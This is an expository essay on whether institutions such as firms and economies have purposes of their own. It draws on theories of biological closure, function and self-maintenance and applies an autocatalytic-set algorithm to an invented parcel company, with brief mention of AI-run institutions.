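# AI-run institutions and economies as self-maintaining systems with purposes of their own

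## What it means for an institution to have a purpose of its own

Companies, government departments, courts and markets often outlast everyone who takes part in them. Sociologists call them institutions, a word they typically use, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions*, for complex social forms that reproduce themselves. Some philosophers of biology hold that a living thing has a purpose of its own because its activity maintains the conditions it needs to exist. People have long asked whether something similar is true of institutions, and Herbert Spencer was already comparing them to the organs of a body in the nineteenth century. The question matters more in practice as AI systems take over people's work, because an institution that can keep going with few people in it might do so in ways that harm people.

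In an invented example, two brothers set up a company in 1920 to make bicycle lamps. The brothers, the people they hired and the cyclists who bought the lamps are all dead, and the company now sells sensors to carmakers. When its biggest customer leaves, the managers cut costs, borrow against the factory and send the sales staff to find other buyers. Nobody suggests that the company should close because the brothers' plan is over. Whose purpose do the managers serve when they keep the company in business?

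This purpose can hardly belong to the brothers, who wanted to sell lamps. The shareholders want a return, but selling the assets might give them one. The staff want wages, which they could perhaps earn elsewhere, and the carmakers will buy sensors from anyone who makes good ones. All these people have some reason to prefer that the company continue, but its survival need not be the goal of any of them.

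One reply is that a company is simply its people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Kirk Ludwig takes this view of the US Supreme Court. He holds that the Court is the group of everyone who is ever a member, and that what it does at a given time is what the justices of that time do. By the same reasoning, the lamp company's purpose is whatever its present members intend. This may well be right about who acts, but it doesn't explain why successive members, who joined for different reasons and want different things, keep doing what keeps the company going. Part of the reason may be the arrangement they join, in which sales pay wages, wages bring in workers, and the workers make the things to sell.

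### A knife, a candle flame and a cell

A knife has a purpose because somebody made it, or uses it, to cut. This purpose is assigned, meaning that a designer, owner or user supplies it from outside, and cutting does nothing to keep the knife in existence. An intrinsic purpose has its basis in the system itself. In *What Makes Biological Organisation Teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2014) argue that this basis is circular, because the effects of an organism's activity help to determine the conditions of the organism's existence. On this view, the organism's purpose is to maintain those conditions.

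A candle flame falls somewhere between the knife and the organism. It keeps the temperature high enough for burning and turns solid wax into vapour that can burn. The rising hot air draws in fresh oxygen and carries off the waste gases. Mossio and Bich take this description from the theorist Mark Bickhard, who calls what the flame does self-maintenance, meaning that a system's own activity contributes to its continued existence. The flame only contributes, since it makes neither the wax nor the air, and no known system sustains itself unaided.

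Researchers disagree about whether the flame has a purpose of its own. Some think it helps to maintain itself, while others think its surroundings determine everything it does and observers merely project self-maintenance onto it. Mossio and Bich accept that if the flame does help to maintain itself in the relevant way, it has a minimal intrinsic purpose.

On either view, the flame has no parts with functions. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, point out that the chemicals in a flame all contribute to the same result, the flame itself, so nobody can distinguish their contributions to its upkeep. In a living cell, the contributions are distinguishable. The membrane keeps the substances inside at workable concentrations, while DNA serves as a template for proteins, which decay quickly and need constant replacement. The cell in turn produces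 and maintains both the membrane and the DNA. A part's function, in this sense, is what it does to help maintain the whole on which it depends.

The membrane is also an example of a constraint, something that channels a process while staying unchanged over the time the process takes. Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, gives the examples of a pipe, which directs a flow of water, and an enzyme, which makes a chemical reaction possible without being part of what reacts. The pipe will corrode eventually, but not in the time a litre of water takes to run through it. Similarly, an institution's rule that two managers must sign every large payment channels the payment and stays the same while the payment is made, though the board may rewrite it next year. The constraints in a cell also depend on one another for their upkeep, which philosophers call closure of constraints, whereas water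 does not build or repair the pipe it runs through.

Immanuel Kant described this kind of circle in his *Critique of Judgment* (1790). He held that a thing is a natural end if it is "cause and effect of itself" (*Kant on Teleological Thinking and Its Failures*, 2013). He added that its parts produce one another and so produce the whole, and that each part, like an organ, exists for the sake of the others and of the whole (passage quoted in Mossio, Bich and Moreno, 2013).

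A thing can have both an assigned purpose and an intrinsic one. A dairy cow's purpose for the farmer is to give milk, but her heart, lungs and gut work to keep her alive whether or not the farmer makes money. The lamp company may be like the cow, with a purpose of its own whatever purpose its owners assign it. Or it may be like the knife, in which case saying that the company "wants" to survive is a loose way of describing the people who use it.

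### Three grounds for ascribing a purpose

People may attribute a purpose to an institution based on what people want from it, the past effects that explain why its features still exist, or what its parts do now to maintain it. These grounds often point to different purposes for the same institution.

An institution's purpose might come from what people want. John Searle holds that people assign all functions in the light of their values, and that even the heart has the function of pumping blood only because people value life. Seumas Miller ties an institution's function to an end that its participants share. *The functions of institutions* (Hindriks and Guala, 2019) criticises both views, and against Miller it uses the example of a university whose defining end is to acquire and spread knowledge. The lecturers might care only about publications, the office staff about having a job, and the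 president about her pet projects. The university's actual function in society might be to show employers which graduates are able and hard-working, or to preserve the social networks of the well-off. So the end in the university's charter need not be anyone's actual aim, and the effect that keeps the university open need not match either the charter or those aims. Hindriks and Guala still use people's values as the standard for judging and redesigning institutions.

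The appeal to the past comes from the philosophy of biology. Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is to do Z when the thing is there because it does Z, and Z results from its being there. Biologists usually explain the "because" by natural selection: animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood. For institutions, Hindriks and Guala explain it by the benefits of cooperation. Money lets a butcher get vegetables from a grower who does not want meat, which helps explain why people still use it. An explanation of this kind can surprise the participants. For example, sociologists might discover that churches last because they hold communities together, although the dictionary gives their purpose as promoting worship.

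Mossio and colleagues object that a function defined purely by past selection gives no information about what a part does in the present system. Suppose the lamp company opened a safety office in the 1970s to comply with a law. Parliament has since repealed the law, and the office survives because insurers will not cover the factory without its reports. Somebody who knew only why the company created the office would get its present role wrong. The objection has less force against Hindriks and Guala than against the biological theories, because Hindriks and Guala set out to explain why an institution persists, and such an explanation has to cover the present.

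The remaining candidate is what the parts do now. The heart pumps blood, which keeps the body alive, and the living body keeps the heart alive. Mossio and colleagues define a function as a contribution to this kind of circular upkeep. In the lamp company, the equivalent would be a sales department that brings in the money to pay for itself and for the factory and accounts office it depends on.

The rest of this report bases an institution's purposes on present upkeep, meaning what its parts do now to keep it running. If a purpose consists in what somebody wants from an institution, it belongs to that person and not to the institution. Past selection is a poor guide because AI systems that replace staff change what the parts of an institution do, so the reasons a department survived under human managers may be little help in explaining what keeps the institution running afterwards. Claims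 about present upkeep are also easier to check, at least in principle, because one can remove a part and see whether the rest fails or has to reorganise.

The philosophers who developed this account had organisms in mind, and some critics reject it even for organisms. *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2022) argues that non-living processes such as autocatalysis, in which the products of a reaction speed up that same reaction, can have the defining features of self-production without having any purpose. If so, showing that the lamp company maintains itself would not be enough to show that it has a purpose. It would still be worth knowing whether a company keeps itself going, and who is worse off as a result, even if "purpose" is the wrong word for it.

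### What an intrinsic purpose does not imply

An institution could have an intrinsic purpose without being conscious or intending anything. A cell has such a purpose on the account above, though nobody supposes that it has plans. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, credit cybernetics, the study of control and feedback that emerged in the 1940s, with helping to separate goal-directed organisation from conscious intention. They also warn against inferring a goal wherever something stays stable. A thermostat and a cell both keep conditions stable, but a user assigns the thermostat its function, whereas the cell's activity serves to maintain the cell itself.

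Philosophers disagree about whether institutions have minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on institutions lists Peter French, Christian List and Philip Pettit among those who treat institutions as agents in their own right. Searle, Miller and Ludwig deny that collective bodies have mental states. Ludwig reads "Germany intends to invade Poland" as a statement about the intentions of individual Germans. His reading leaves open whether the parts of a state keep one another in existence.

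An intrinsic purpose also doesn't give an institution any claim to survive. The same entry mentions a corrupt police force, one of whose actual functions might be to enrich most of its officers, but it doesn't follow that the force ought to enrich them.

The entry also describes an organisation as a structure of roles that human beings occupy, but that description may not fit an AI-run institution. In such an institution, AI systems make or carry out most of the decisions that keep it operating, such as what to buy, whom to pay and when to borrow. This is a matter of degree. Using software to forecast demand does not make the lamp company AI-run, but it would be largely AI-run if AI systems set its prices, chose its suppliers, negotiated its loans and assigned people the remaining work, even if its shareholders and customers were still human. Whether those AI systems have goals or experiences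 of their own is a separate question, because a program, like a clerk, can help to keep a company going without caring whether it survives.

### Three questions to keep apart

Worries about institutions with purposes of their own tend to run together three questions:

1. Does the institution maintain itself?
2. Does survival steer its decisions?
3. Does what preserves it conflict with human interests?

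An institution can maintain itself without anyone aiming to preserve it. Where everyone drives on the left, for example, driving on the right would be foolish, so people keep left, which gives others a reason to do the same. The rule lasts because of the behaviour it produces, but no driver keeps left in order to preserve it, and nobody adjusts it when it seems to be weakening.

Bich thinks a similar gap matters in biology. He argues that self-production alone is not enough to explain how living things pursue their ends, because they also regulate themselves by adjusting what they do as conditions change, in ways that keep them alive. A candle flame cannot do this, and does not burn more slowly as its wax runs out. The lamp company's move from lamps to sensors looks more like regulation, though we would still need to show that the company itself changed course, and not just a few managers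 who wanted to keep their jobs. An organisation that does act to survive may neglect the work it was set up to do, which sociologists call goal displacement.

Decisions made for an institution's survival need not harm people. Suppose the lamp company's engineers find that a sensor fails in cold weather. The directors order a recall only because they expect lawsuits to ruin the company otherwise, and drivers are safer for it. Now suppose the courts are slow and the company is short of cash. The same directors may keep quiet about the fault. They are just as concerned with survival as before, but the company can now survive without treating its customers decently. This is why it matters whether an institution depends on people for their work, purchases, taxes, consent or membership. Some researchers fear that AI will erode this dependence step by step, and they call the resulting loss of human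 influence gradual disempowerment.

A social norm can also last and keep doing harm without anyone maintaining it. Sally Haslanger has argued that prevailing gender norms often disadvantage women. Hindriks and Guala suggest that such norms might persist because they help couples earn more and raise children, even when the partners share the gains unequally. They cite Ann Cudd's observation that, once the roles are in place, women too have an interest in conforming to them, even if they resent the result.

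## How parts that maintain one another give a system a purpose

In the water cycle, rain fills rivers and lakes, and water evaporating from them forms the clouds that bring more rain. Few people would say that this cycle has a purpose. If a cell has a purpose and the water cycle does not, their parts must depend on one another in different ways. Montévil and Mossio (2015) try to state that difference exactly in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*.

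This account distinguishes constraints, such as a water pipe, from the processes they channel. A process is a change, such as a chemical reaction, that uses up, alters or produces something. In this view, living things are unusual because of how their constraints depend on one another.

### Constraint, dependence and closure

Take a process A → B, in which A becomes B. Something, call it C, is a constraint on this process at a time scale τ (the Greek letter tau) if it meets two conditions:

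1. B comes about differently with C than without it.
2. Over the time τ, the process leaves unchanged the features of C that make this difference.

Blood vessels are a constraint on the movement of oxygen. They carry it close to every cell, whereas without them it would only diffuse through the body. Their shape stays the same while oxygen travels from the lungs to the tissues. Over longer periods the body grows new vessels, so the definition of a constraint has to include a time scale. An enzyme changes briefly when it binds to the molecules whose reaction it speeds up, but it has returned to its original state by the time the reaction is complete.

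A constraint gives no matter or energy to the process it channels. Montévil and Mossio argue that this holds even for the heart, which seems to push energy into the blood. They say the energy comes from chemicals stored in the heart's muscle cells, which the heartbeat uses up. So A is the stored chemical energy and B is the energy of the moving blood. The constraint is what they call the architecture of the heart, the arrangement of its fibres, chambers and electrical wiring, which is almost the same after a beat as before it.

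Constraints wear out eventually, and something has to repair or replace them. Constraint C₁ depends on constraint C₂ when C₂ channels a process that produces the features C₁ needs in order to do its work. With the constraint written on the arrow, the two processes are:

A₁ —C₁→ B₁ (at τ₁)

A₂ —C₂→ C₁ (at τ₂)

C₁ does the channelling in the first line and is the product in the second. If C₁ is an enzyme, C₂ could be the ribosomes, the cell's machinery for building proteins. The ribosomes build the enzyme by following a sequence carried by messenger RNA, and the process uses up neither the ribosomes nor the RNA.

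A feature depends directly on a part when no later step contributes to that feature, and indirectly when one does. Messenger RNA directly affects how many copies of an enzyme the cell makes, but it affects the enzyme's final shape only indirectly, because other proteins act on the enzyme afterwards.

A set of constraints is closed, in Montévil and Mossio's strict sense, when:

1. every constraint in the set depends directly on at least one other constraint in the set;
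2. every constraint in the set has at least one other that depends on it, directly or indirectly;
3. nobody could divide the set into two sets that are each closed.

The third condition ensures that the definition picks out one system, not two that happen to lie side by side. Montévil and Mossio illustrate it with five constraints. C₁, C₂, C₃ and C₄ each depend on another constraint, and C₂, C₃, C₄ and C₅ each support another. Only C₂, C₃ and C₄ do both, so only they form the closed set. The system maintains C₁ but gets nothing back from it, and it relies on C₅ without maintaining it.

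A closed set also has to mix fast constraints with slow ones. Suppose C₃ maintains C₂, C₄ maintains C₃, and C₂ maintains C₄, all at different speeds. If each worked more slowly than the one it maintains, C₃ would be slower than C₂, C₄ slower than C₃, and C₂ slower than C₄, which is impossible. So at least one faster constraint must maintain a slower one. Montévil and Mossio give the example of alkaline phosphatase, a protein that the body makes much faster than the bone whose hardening it controls. A snapshot therefore cannot show whether a system is closed. For an adult mammal, the description has to cover timescales from fractions of a second to a good part of a lifetime.

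### The heart and its vessels

Let C₁ now be the architecture of the heart, and C₂ the network of blood vessels, including the coronary arteries that supply the heart muscle. C₁ channels the conversion of chemical energy into blood flow, and τ₁ is about a second, the length of a heartbeat. C₂ channels oxygen and nutrients to the tissues, and τ₂ is about a minute, the time blood takes to circulate through the body.

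The heart (C₁) and the blood vessels (C₂) depend on each other for upkeep. The heart's muscle cells replace their proteins over days and weeks with material that the coronary arteries deliver. The vessel walls are living tissue too, and they die if the heart stops pumping blood.

The heart and vessels do not form a closed set, because they depend on each other only indirectly. The last steps of repair happen inside the cells, where ribosomes and enzymes build new proteins from raw material the blood has delivered. Anyone who traces the direct dependences soon has to add the machinery of the cells, and then the lungs, gut and kidneys. Montévil and Mossio make a similar point about the heart and lungs, which depend on each other although only the whole organism is closed. Since nobody has a complete list of the constraints in any organism, they apply the word "closure" to the largest set of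 mutually dependent constraints in the best description available.

In a closed set of constraints, the constraints maintain one another, but matter and energy still flow in and out. An animal, for example, takes in food and oxygen and gives out heat and waste. The constraints could not last without this flow, because they decay and rebuilding them takes work. The biologist Stuart Kauffman, whose idea Montévil and Mossio build on, treats work as energy released under constraint. Petrol burning in the open air only gives off heat, but inside a cylinder it moves a piston. The cylinder came from a factory, whereas an organism uses part of its work to rebuild its own equivalents of the cylinder, which it can do only while it has a supply of energy.

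An organism can also replace many of its constraints while staying closed. A caterpillar loses its chewing jaws and becomes a butterfly with a feeding tube. The mutual dependence has to last, but the parts involved in it can change.

Requiring dependence to be direct helps to decide where one system ends and another begins. Montévil and Mossio imagine a group of people in which some hunt and others cook. The hunters and cooks need each other, but further steps come between the hunt and anybody's nourishment, so dependence on the hunters is probably indirect. If so, the group divides into several closed systems, one for each person. This conclusion is provisional because it seems to depend on how finely one describes the steps, and Montévil and Mossio leave the finer description for later work. Still, the example gives a reason not to assume that any division of labour, including the one inside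 a firm, amounts to closure.

Some organisms do depend directly on each other, as Montévil and Mossio suppose partners in a symbiosis do, and the largest closed set then includes both. To find the boundary between them, they propose counting the dependences, K(V), inside a volume V. As V expands through the first organism, K(V) rises steeply. It levels off at the organism's edge and rises again when V reaches the second. By this measure, being a system in one's own right is a matter of degree. Montévil and Mossio guess, for instance, that a free-living single-celled organism would score higher than a cell in an animal's body.

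### From closure to purpose

None of this mentions purposes yet. Mossio and Bich supply the argument that gets from closure to purpose, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The effects of an organism's activity help to determine whether the conditions for its existence hold.
2. They do this by self-constraint, meaning that the organism produces and maintains some of the constraints that channel its own activity.
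3. So the organism's activity goes on partly because of the effects it has.
4. If a system's activity goes on because it secures certain conditions, and no designer or user has to arrange this, those conditions can count as the system's own goal.
5. So an organism has a goal of its own, which is to maintain its conditions of existence.

In the third step, causes still come before their effects. This morning's heartbeats fed the muscle that beats this afternoon, and no heartbeat causes itself. The step may sound as if it reverses that order, which is the reason physicists gave up explaining things by their purposes. But the circle appears only when one describes what depends on what and leaves out the dates. Mossio and Bich take this move from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. In Rosen's terms, if x brings about y, and y contributes to the existence of x, then y is what x is for.

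The second step excludes the water cycle. The philosopher Georg Toepfer has argued that circular systems of this kind have purposes, and it would be hard to disagree with him if circular causation were enough. Mossio and Bich object that each stage of the water cycle simply turns into the next. The slope of the land channels the river, but the water cycle did not make the slope. A river does cut into its bed, but the water would keep circulating even if it didn't. External conditions are enough to keep the water cycle going but not a cat, because many of the constraints a cat needs exist only as long as the cat is active.

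Feedback would not supply the second step either, since a warm room does not build or repair its thermostat. Mossio and Bich object that cybernetics defines a goal as the range within which a mechanism keeps some quantity, whether an engineer chose that range or an organism needs it to survive.

The fourth step deserves the most scrutiny because it is a proposal about what should count as a goal, while the first two are claims about how organisms work, which biologists can check. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who introduced autopoiesis (a system's continual production of the components that produce it), accepted that an organism's parts maintain one another but insisted that living systems have no goals. Mossio and Bich answer that this refusal blurs the difference between living things and everything else. That is a reason to mark the difference somehow, though perhaps not a decisive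 reason to mark it with the word "goal". An advantage of the proposal is that it explains what people seem to mean when they say that an animal's activity is for something and a river's is not. The five steps would also apply to anything that met the first two, although Mossio and Bich think closure is very unlikely outside the living world.

### Functions and failures

Five years earlier, Mossio and colleagues had already used this kind of circle to say which parts of a system have functions. A part has a function, in their view, if and only if:

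1. it contributes to maintaining the system's organisation;
2. that organisation helps to produce and maintain the part;
3. the system produces several distinct structures that contribute to its upkeep in different ways.

The heart meets all three conditions. Oxygen fails the second because the body needs it but does not make it, so Mossio and colleagues call it useful but say it has no function. A heart valve that no longer shuts properly fails the first. The body still produces and maintains it, but it has stopped contributing as valves do, so it is dysfunctional.

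The third condition is why a flame's ingredients have no functions. The 2009 paper used "closure" broadly enough to cover flames, so it needed a separate requirement for distinct contributions. The later definition hardly needs that requirement, since a flame produces at most one constraint of its own and a closed set needs at least two. Similarly, a molecule that does nothing except help to make copies of itself has no function, because there is only one contribution. If some of the copies start making a membrane that keeps the raw materials close by, the molecule and the membrane help maintain the whole in different ways, and each has a function.

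A part can have a function even if the system can survive without it. Blind people survive, though they have to find their way around by other means. Mossio and colleagues say that sighted and blind people have different "regimes of self-maintenance", or different ways that the same kind of creature can stay alive. Eyes have a function in the sighted regime because so much else in it relies on seeing.

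This means the account counts a fairly wide range of effects as functions. Mossio and colleagues accept that a nose, which warms and moistens air, may also have the secondary function of holding up glasses, because a person who relies on glasses has a more complicated way of staying alive. They even allow that the noise of the heart might have a function where doctors use it for diagnosis.

Functions bring norms with them, meaning standards that a part can meet or fail to meet. People say that a heart is supposed to pump, and that a weak heart does it badly. Mossio and colleagues derive this standard from the fact that the system must behave in certain ways to keep existing. They conclude that the system's conditions of existence are the norms of its activity, and that its parts are supposed to do whatever they contribute to meeting those conditions.

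### Why regulation makes a difference

This derivation has a gap, even for those who like it. A set of constraints is either closed or not, and an organism is either alive or dead. A healthy cat and a cat with a fever are both alive, and the constraints in each still maintain one another. If continued existence is the only standard, both cats meet it equally well, and the derivation doesn't explain why the fever is bad for the cat.

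In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued, against the theory of autopoiesis, that self-production alone gives a system only two possibilities, to carry on or to disintegrate. Such a system may be robust enough to survive a good deal of disturbance without responding to how close it is to disintegrating. Di Paolo calls the missing ability adaptivity. An adaptive system can distinguish changes that take it towards the limits of its survival from changes that take it away from them, and it counteracts the dangerous ones before it reaches the limit. Its circumstances can then be better or worse for it while it is still alive.

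When somebody stands up quickly, for example, their blood pressure drops, and sensors in the walls of the large arteries detect this. Nerves then make the heart beat faster and the vessels narrow. In the notation above, this reflex is a further constraint that acts on C₁ and C₂ and changes how they work. Organisational theorists call this a second-order constraint, and they call what it does regulation.

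An observer can grade a system's states without any of this, for example by ranking a candle with a centimetre of wax left as nearer to going out than a new one. But the ranking makes no difference to what either flame does. In the person standing up, nearness to danger changes what the body does next, so the distinction between better and worse affects the body itself and doesn't exist only for an observer. This seems to be the best reading of Di Paolo's argument. The regulation also has to protect the existence of the system that carries it out, which a thermostat's does not.

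### From "needed" to "ought"

Corti (2023), in *Organizational normativity and teleology*, accepts that organisms are closed and that this helps to explain them, but he denies that any norm follows. He disputes the claim that a system must behave in a certain way because otherwise it would cease to exist.

He compares it with an argument about rain. Rain can exist only if the sun warms a body of water, but it would be absurd to conclude that the sun ought to warm the water, or that this is its function. The argument goes from a true statement about what one thing needs in order to exist to a claim about how another thing is supposed to behave, without justifying that step.

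Corti argues that the parts of a system can depend on one another without that dependence being a norm for the system. He expects defenders to object that rain is not a closed system. In a closed system, C₁ helps to produce C₂ and C₂ helps to produce C₁, so if either fails, both disappear. Corti replies that this only adds more facts about causes. In his view, it makes no difference whether "existence" means being produced or being maintained, or whether the thing that exists is a single part or the whole organism.

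Corti also suggests that the inference looks natural because people tend to think it good that living creatures exist, and they read this into the premise. Organisational theorists also write of systems "acting" to maintain themselves, which borrows from talk about human action, where goals and norms are already assumed. A defender could openly add the premise that an organism's existence is good, but that premise would need its own argument, and the account was supposed to derive norms from natural facts without assuming any values. Justin Garson complains that the account admits too many functions, which Corti considers a symptom of the same mistake.

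The best reply probably begins by conceding that the "must" in "a heart must pump" is conditional, meaning that the heart must pump if the animal is to stay alive. Corti himself says in a note that the necessity is of this kind. But there is a conditional about rain as well, since the sun must warm the water if rain is to fall. The defender still has to explain why the first conditional gives a standard for hearts and the second doesn't give one for the sun.

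The sun would go on shining if it never rained again. An observer could judge it by how much rain it produces or how well it ripens grapes, and nothing about the sun makes one test more appropriate than the other. A heart, however, keeps its structure only as long as the body it supplies stays alive. Pumping therefore helps explain why the heart is still there, while taking up room in the chest does not. So closure, the dependence of parts on one another, determines which of the many possible standards applies to a part, whatever the observer cares about. In an animal that regulates itself, the body also corrects some departures from that standard.

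Corti would say that these are all still facts about causes, and he would be right. The reply uses them to establish a standard that belongs to the heart in a way that no standard belongs to the sun, which is enough to distinguish a working valve from a defective one. It does not establish an "ought" that gives anybody a reason to act. A tapeworm's hooks can also work well or badly by this standard, but it does not follow that the host should want them to work well.

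A defender who concedes this much is close to Corti's own suggestion of stipulating the norm. Theorists would define what a part "ought" to do as what it contributes to a closed system, and they would justify the definition by how much it helps to explain. Corti compares this with the philosopher Ruth Millikan's use of theoretical definitions, but wonders how objective a stipulated norm could be. Perhaps theorists choose the definition, and the facts then determine whether a particular valve is defective. This is weaker than what Mossio and colleagues claimed, but it preserves their distinction between function and failure.

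Corti's objection does not favor the view that functions come from past selection, because natural selection is also a causal process. Earlier hearts spread because they pumped blood, but it does not follow that this heart ought to pump. Corti says that critics have raised this difficulty against the selection theory too. The two accounts therefore have roughly equal trouble explaining norms, so the choice between them depends on other considerations.

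Mossio and Bich point out that the selection and organisational accounts both rely on a circle in which effects help to explain what exists. Selection theorists find this circle in a lineage, where the successes of ancestors explain the traits of their descendants, while organisational theorists find it within a single living thing. The two accounts usually give a part the same function, because the contributions a body most basically depends on tend to be ancient ones that selection has favoured. They differ about a trait that has lost the use for which selection favoured it. On the standard selection theory it still has its old function, while Mossio and colleagues say that it no longer does. A new trait that already helps to keep its bearer alive, but has no history of selection, has a function on the organisational account but not on the standard selection theory.

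Mossio and Bich argue that their circle is the more basic of the two, since selection can only work on organisms that already stay alive and reproduce. However, the organisational account is weakest at explaining reproduction. Selection easily explains the function of a womb, but a womb does nothing to maintain the woman whose body maintains it. Mossio and colleagues suggest that it helps to maintain a larger system that lasts through many generations and produces each individual in turn. They admit that nobody has yet worked out a theory of such systems.

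## A firm, a bureaucracy and a market taken apart

The example of the hunters and cooks left open whether a firm is a closed system. One can find out how far a firm keeps itself going by listing the things that have to stay in place while it works and asking who maintains each of them.

The example here is an invented company with twelve vans, a rented depot and eighteen staff that delivers parcels for the shops of one town. Theorists dispute whether people's work can count as maintaining a system in the way a cell's chemistry does, but the list is useful either way.

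### The parcel company

The table lists six of the company's constraints. For each, the shorter time is how long the process takes, and the longer time is how long the constraint lasts before it needs renewal. The times are rough guesses.

| Constraint | Process it channels | Time scale | Upkeep inside the company | Upkeep outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vans and depot | Parcels travel from shops to front doors | A day for a round; about eight years for a van | Drivers check tyres and oil; the company pays for repairs | Van makers, a garage, the landlord, the council that mends the roads |
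| Staff skills | Working hours turn into sorted and delivered parcels | A shift; several years until people forget or leave | Experienced drivers teach new ones | Households, schools, driving examiners |
| Dispatch procedure | Each parcel goes to a particular van and route | An hour each morning; a few months between revisions | The dispatcher | A supplier of maps and software |
| Accounts and payroll | Money passes from customers to staff and suppliers | A month; a few years between changes of system | The bookkeeper | The bank, a software supplier, the tax authority |
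| Customer contracts | Orders and payments come in | Days for an order; a year for a contract | The sales manager, and drivers who deliver on time | Customers, courts |
| Legal registration | Debts and property attach to the company and not to its owner | A day for a deal; a year between filings | The owner files a yearly return | The state, through its register, company law and courts |

Every row has entries in both upkeep columns. Of all the rows, the dispatch procedure comes closest to being maintained by the company alone, since the dispatcher can rewrite it whenever the drivers complain about a route. The company does very little to maintain its registration. The owner sends in a form once a year, but the state keeps the register and enforces the law that protects the owner's house from the company's creditors.

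The company produces only some of the skills its drivers need. It spends perhaps two weeks teaching a new driver the rounds. Her parents and teachers spent years teaching her to read an address, turn up on time and keep her temper with strangers, and her household gets her fed and rested for each shift. The company helps to pay for this through wages and taxes, but it doesn't organise any of it.

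### An algorithm for finding a self-sustaining set

The table shows who maintains what, but not whether the parts together form a system that can sustain itself. Researchers who study the origin of life have an algorithm for a similar question in chemistry. It searches for networks of molecules that catalyse, or speed up, one another's formation, starting from simple molecules in the surroundings. Kauffman pioneered the study of these networks, which he and his colleagues call autocatalytic sets.

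*Required Levels of Catalysis for Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets* (Hordijk, Kauffman and Steel, 2011) defines an autocatalytic set by two conditions. Every reaction in the set has a catalyst that the set makes or its surroundings supply, and the reactions can build all their ingredients from what the surroundings supply. The definition doesn't require molecules. *Self-generating autocatalytic networks* (Huson, Xavier and Steel, 2024) gives the example of a factory, which acts as a catalyst because it helps turn raw materials into goods and is still there afterwards. In a firm, the catalysts are things that make its work possible, such as vans and contracts.

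The algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with all the processes, and a list of what the surroundings supply.
2. Work out everything that the processes could make from the supplies, ignoring enabling conditions for the moment.
3. Delete any process with an input or an enabling condition that is neither on the list of supplies nor among the things the processes could make.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing more drops out.

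The processes that remain form the largest autocatalytic set in the system. If none remain, the system has no autocatalytic set. Hordijk and colleagues wrote the algorithm for reactions that need only one catalyst. The version here follows Huson and colleagues, who extended it to processes that need several enabling conditions at once, such as a delivery that needs a van, a driver and a route.

To run it on the parcel company, one has to describe the company as a set of processes.

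| Process | What it uses up | What must be in place | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver parcels | Parcels, fuel, working hours | Vans and depot, skills, dispatch procedure, income | Deliveries |
| Collect payment | Deliveries, customers' money | Contracts, accounts | Income |
| Repair and replace vans | Vehicles and parts | Income, skills | Vans and depot |
| Train staff | Working hours | Income, skills | Skills |
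| Revise the dispatch procedure | Working hours | Income, skills | Dispatch procedure |
| Keep accounts and payroll | Working hours | Income, skills | Accounts |
| Win and renew contracts | Customers' orders | Skills, registration, courts | Contracts |
| Renew registration | Working hours | Accounts, state register | Registration |

The surroundings supply eight things: parcels, fuel, the working hours of people who have been to school, vehicles and parts, customers' money, customers' orders, courts, and the state register.

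Suppose the company also plans to deliver chilled food and to wash the used cool boxes. Chilled delivery would need a refrigerated van, which the company doesn't own and nobody has offered to supply. On the first pass, the algorithm deletes chilled delivery because the van is missing. It keeps box-washing because step 2 ignores enabling conditions and so still counts used boxes as something the company could produce. On the second pass, it deletes box-washing too, because without chilled delivery there are no used boxes. The third pass deletes nothing. The eight processes in the table remain, so the company contains an autocatalytic set, given its supplies.

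Without courts on the list of supplies, the first pass deletes the winning of contracts, which needs courts to enforce them. The second deletes the collection of payment, which needs contracts. The third deletes delivery, repairs, training, dispatch and bookkeeping, which need the income from those payments. The fourth deletes the renewal of registration, which needs accounts, and nothing is left.

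Removing any other supply, or any one of the eight processes, has the same result. The company looks this fragile partly because the description lists only essentials and no substitutes. A real company could use agency drivers for a month, or demand payment in advance if the courts stopped working.

Listing income as an enabling condition is closer to how the company works than listing it as an input, even though the company seems to use income up when it pays a driver. Drivers and garages do the work first and wait until the end of the month for their money. If income is listed as an input to the processes that need it, the algorithm deletes all eight processes on the first pass, because deliveries and income would each need the other to come first.

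The parcel company could not, however, have started from the eight supplies. Huson and colleagues define a stricter kind of set, in which each enabling condition must exist before the process that needs it, so at least one process must be able to run on outside supplies alone. The parcel company has no such process. Somebody had to buy the first vans and hire a driver who already knew the work. In *As the Turbulent Environment in Periods of Accelerated Dynamics Modifies Structures*, Mella and Gazzola make the same point about firms in general. New firms have no earnings yet, so they must get their first capital from investors.

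A company that passes the test may still not survive. The algorithm ignores quantities, so the parcel company would pass even if every delivery cost more than it earned. Hordijk and colleagues treat an autocatalytic set as necessary but not sufficient for a self-sustaining chemistry. The test is also weaker than closure of constraints, because it allows outsiders such as the courts to provide enabling conditions and doesn't check whether the constraints depend on one another directly.

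### From one company to an economy

The company's suppliers are mostly institutions too, and together with the company they may form a larger set. In *The Structure of Autocatalytic Sets* (2012), Hordijk, Steel and Kauffman suggested that a whole economy might be an autocatalytic set, with hammers, conveyor belts and factory machines as its catalysts. Companies and government organisations would be smaller sets inside it, and some would make others possible. They called the idea "perhaps rather speculative".

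Their reason for expecting sets within sets came from chemistry. In one example, an autocatalytic set of five reactions splits into a pair and a group of three, each of which can sustain itself. One reaction in the group of three can also run alone on the supplied ingredients, and the other two join it once a further ingredient is available. If the pair produced that ingredient, the other group could grow from one reaction to three. Similarly, a parcel company opening in a town might make small online shops possible there.

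Hordijk and Kauffman (2022), in *Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets in a Simple Model of Technological Evolution*, later ran the algorithm on simulated economies. Each simulation starts with ten goods and makes new ones by combining up to four of those that already exist. If Mₜ is the number of goods at step t, the expected number at the next step is:

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ + Σ αⁱ · C(Mₜ, i), for i = 1 to 4

Here C(Mₜ, i) is the number of ways to choose i goods out of Mₜ, and αⁱ is the chance that a given combination yields something useful. The number of goods grows slowly for a long time and then explosively. With α at 0.01, as in the simulations, ten goods yield about one new good every ten steps, while 400 goods yield more than thirty in a single step.

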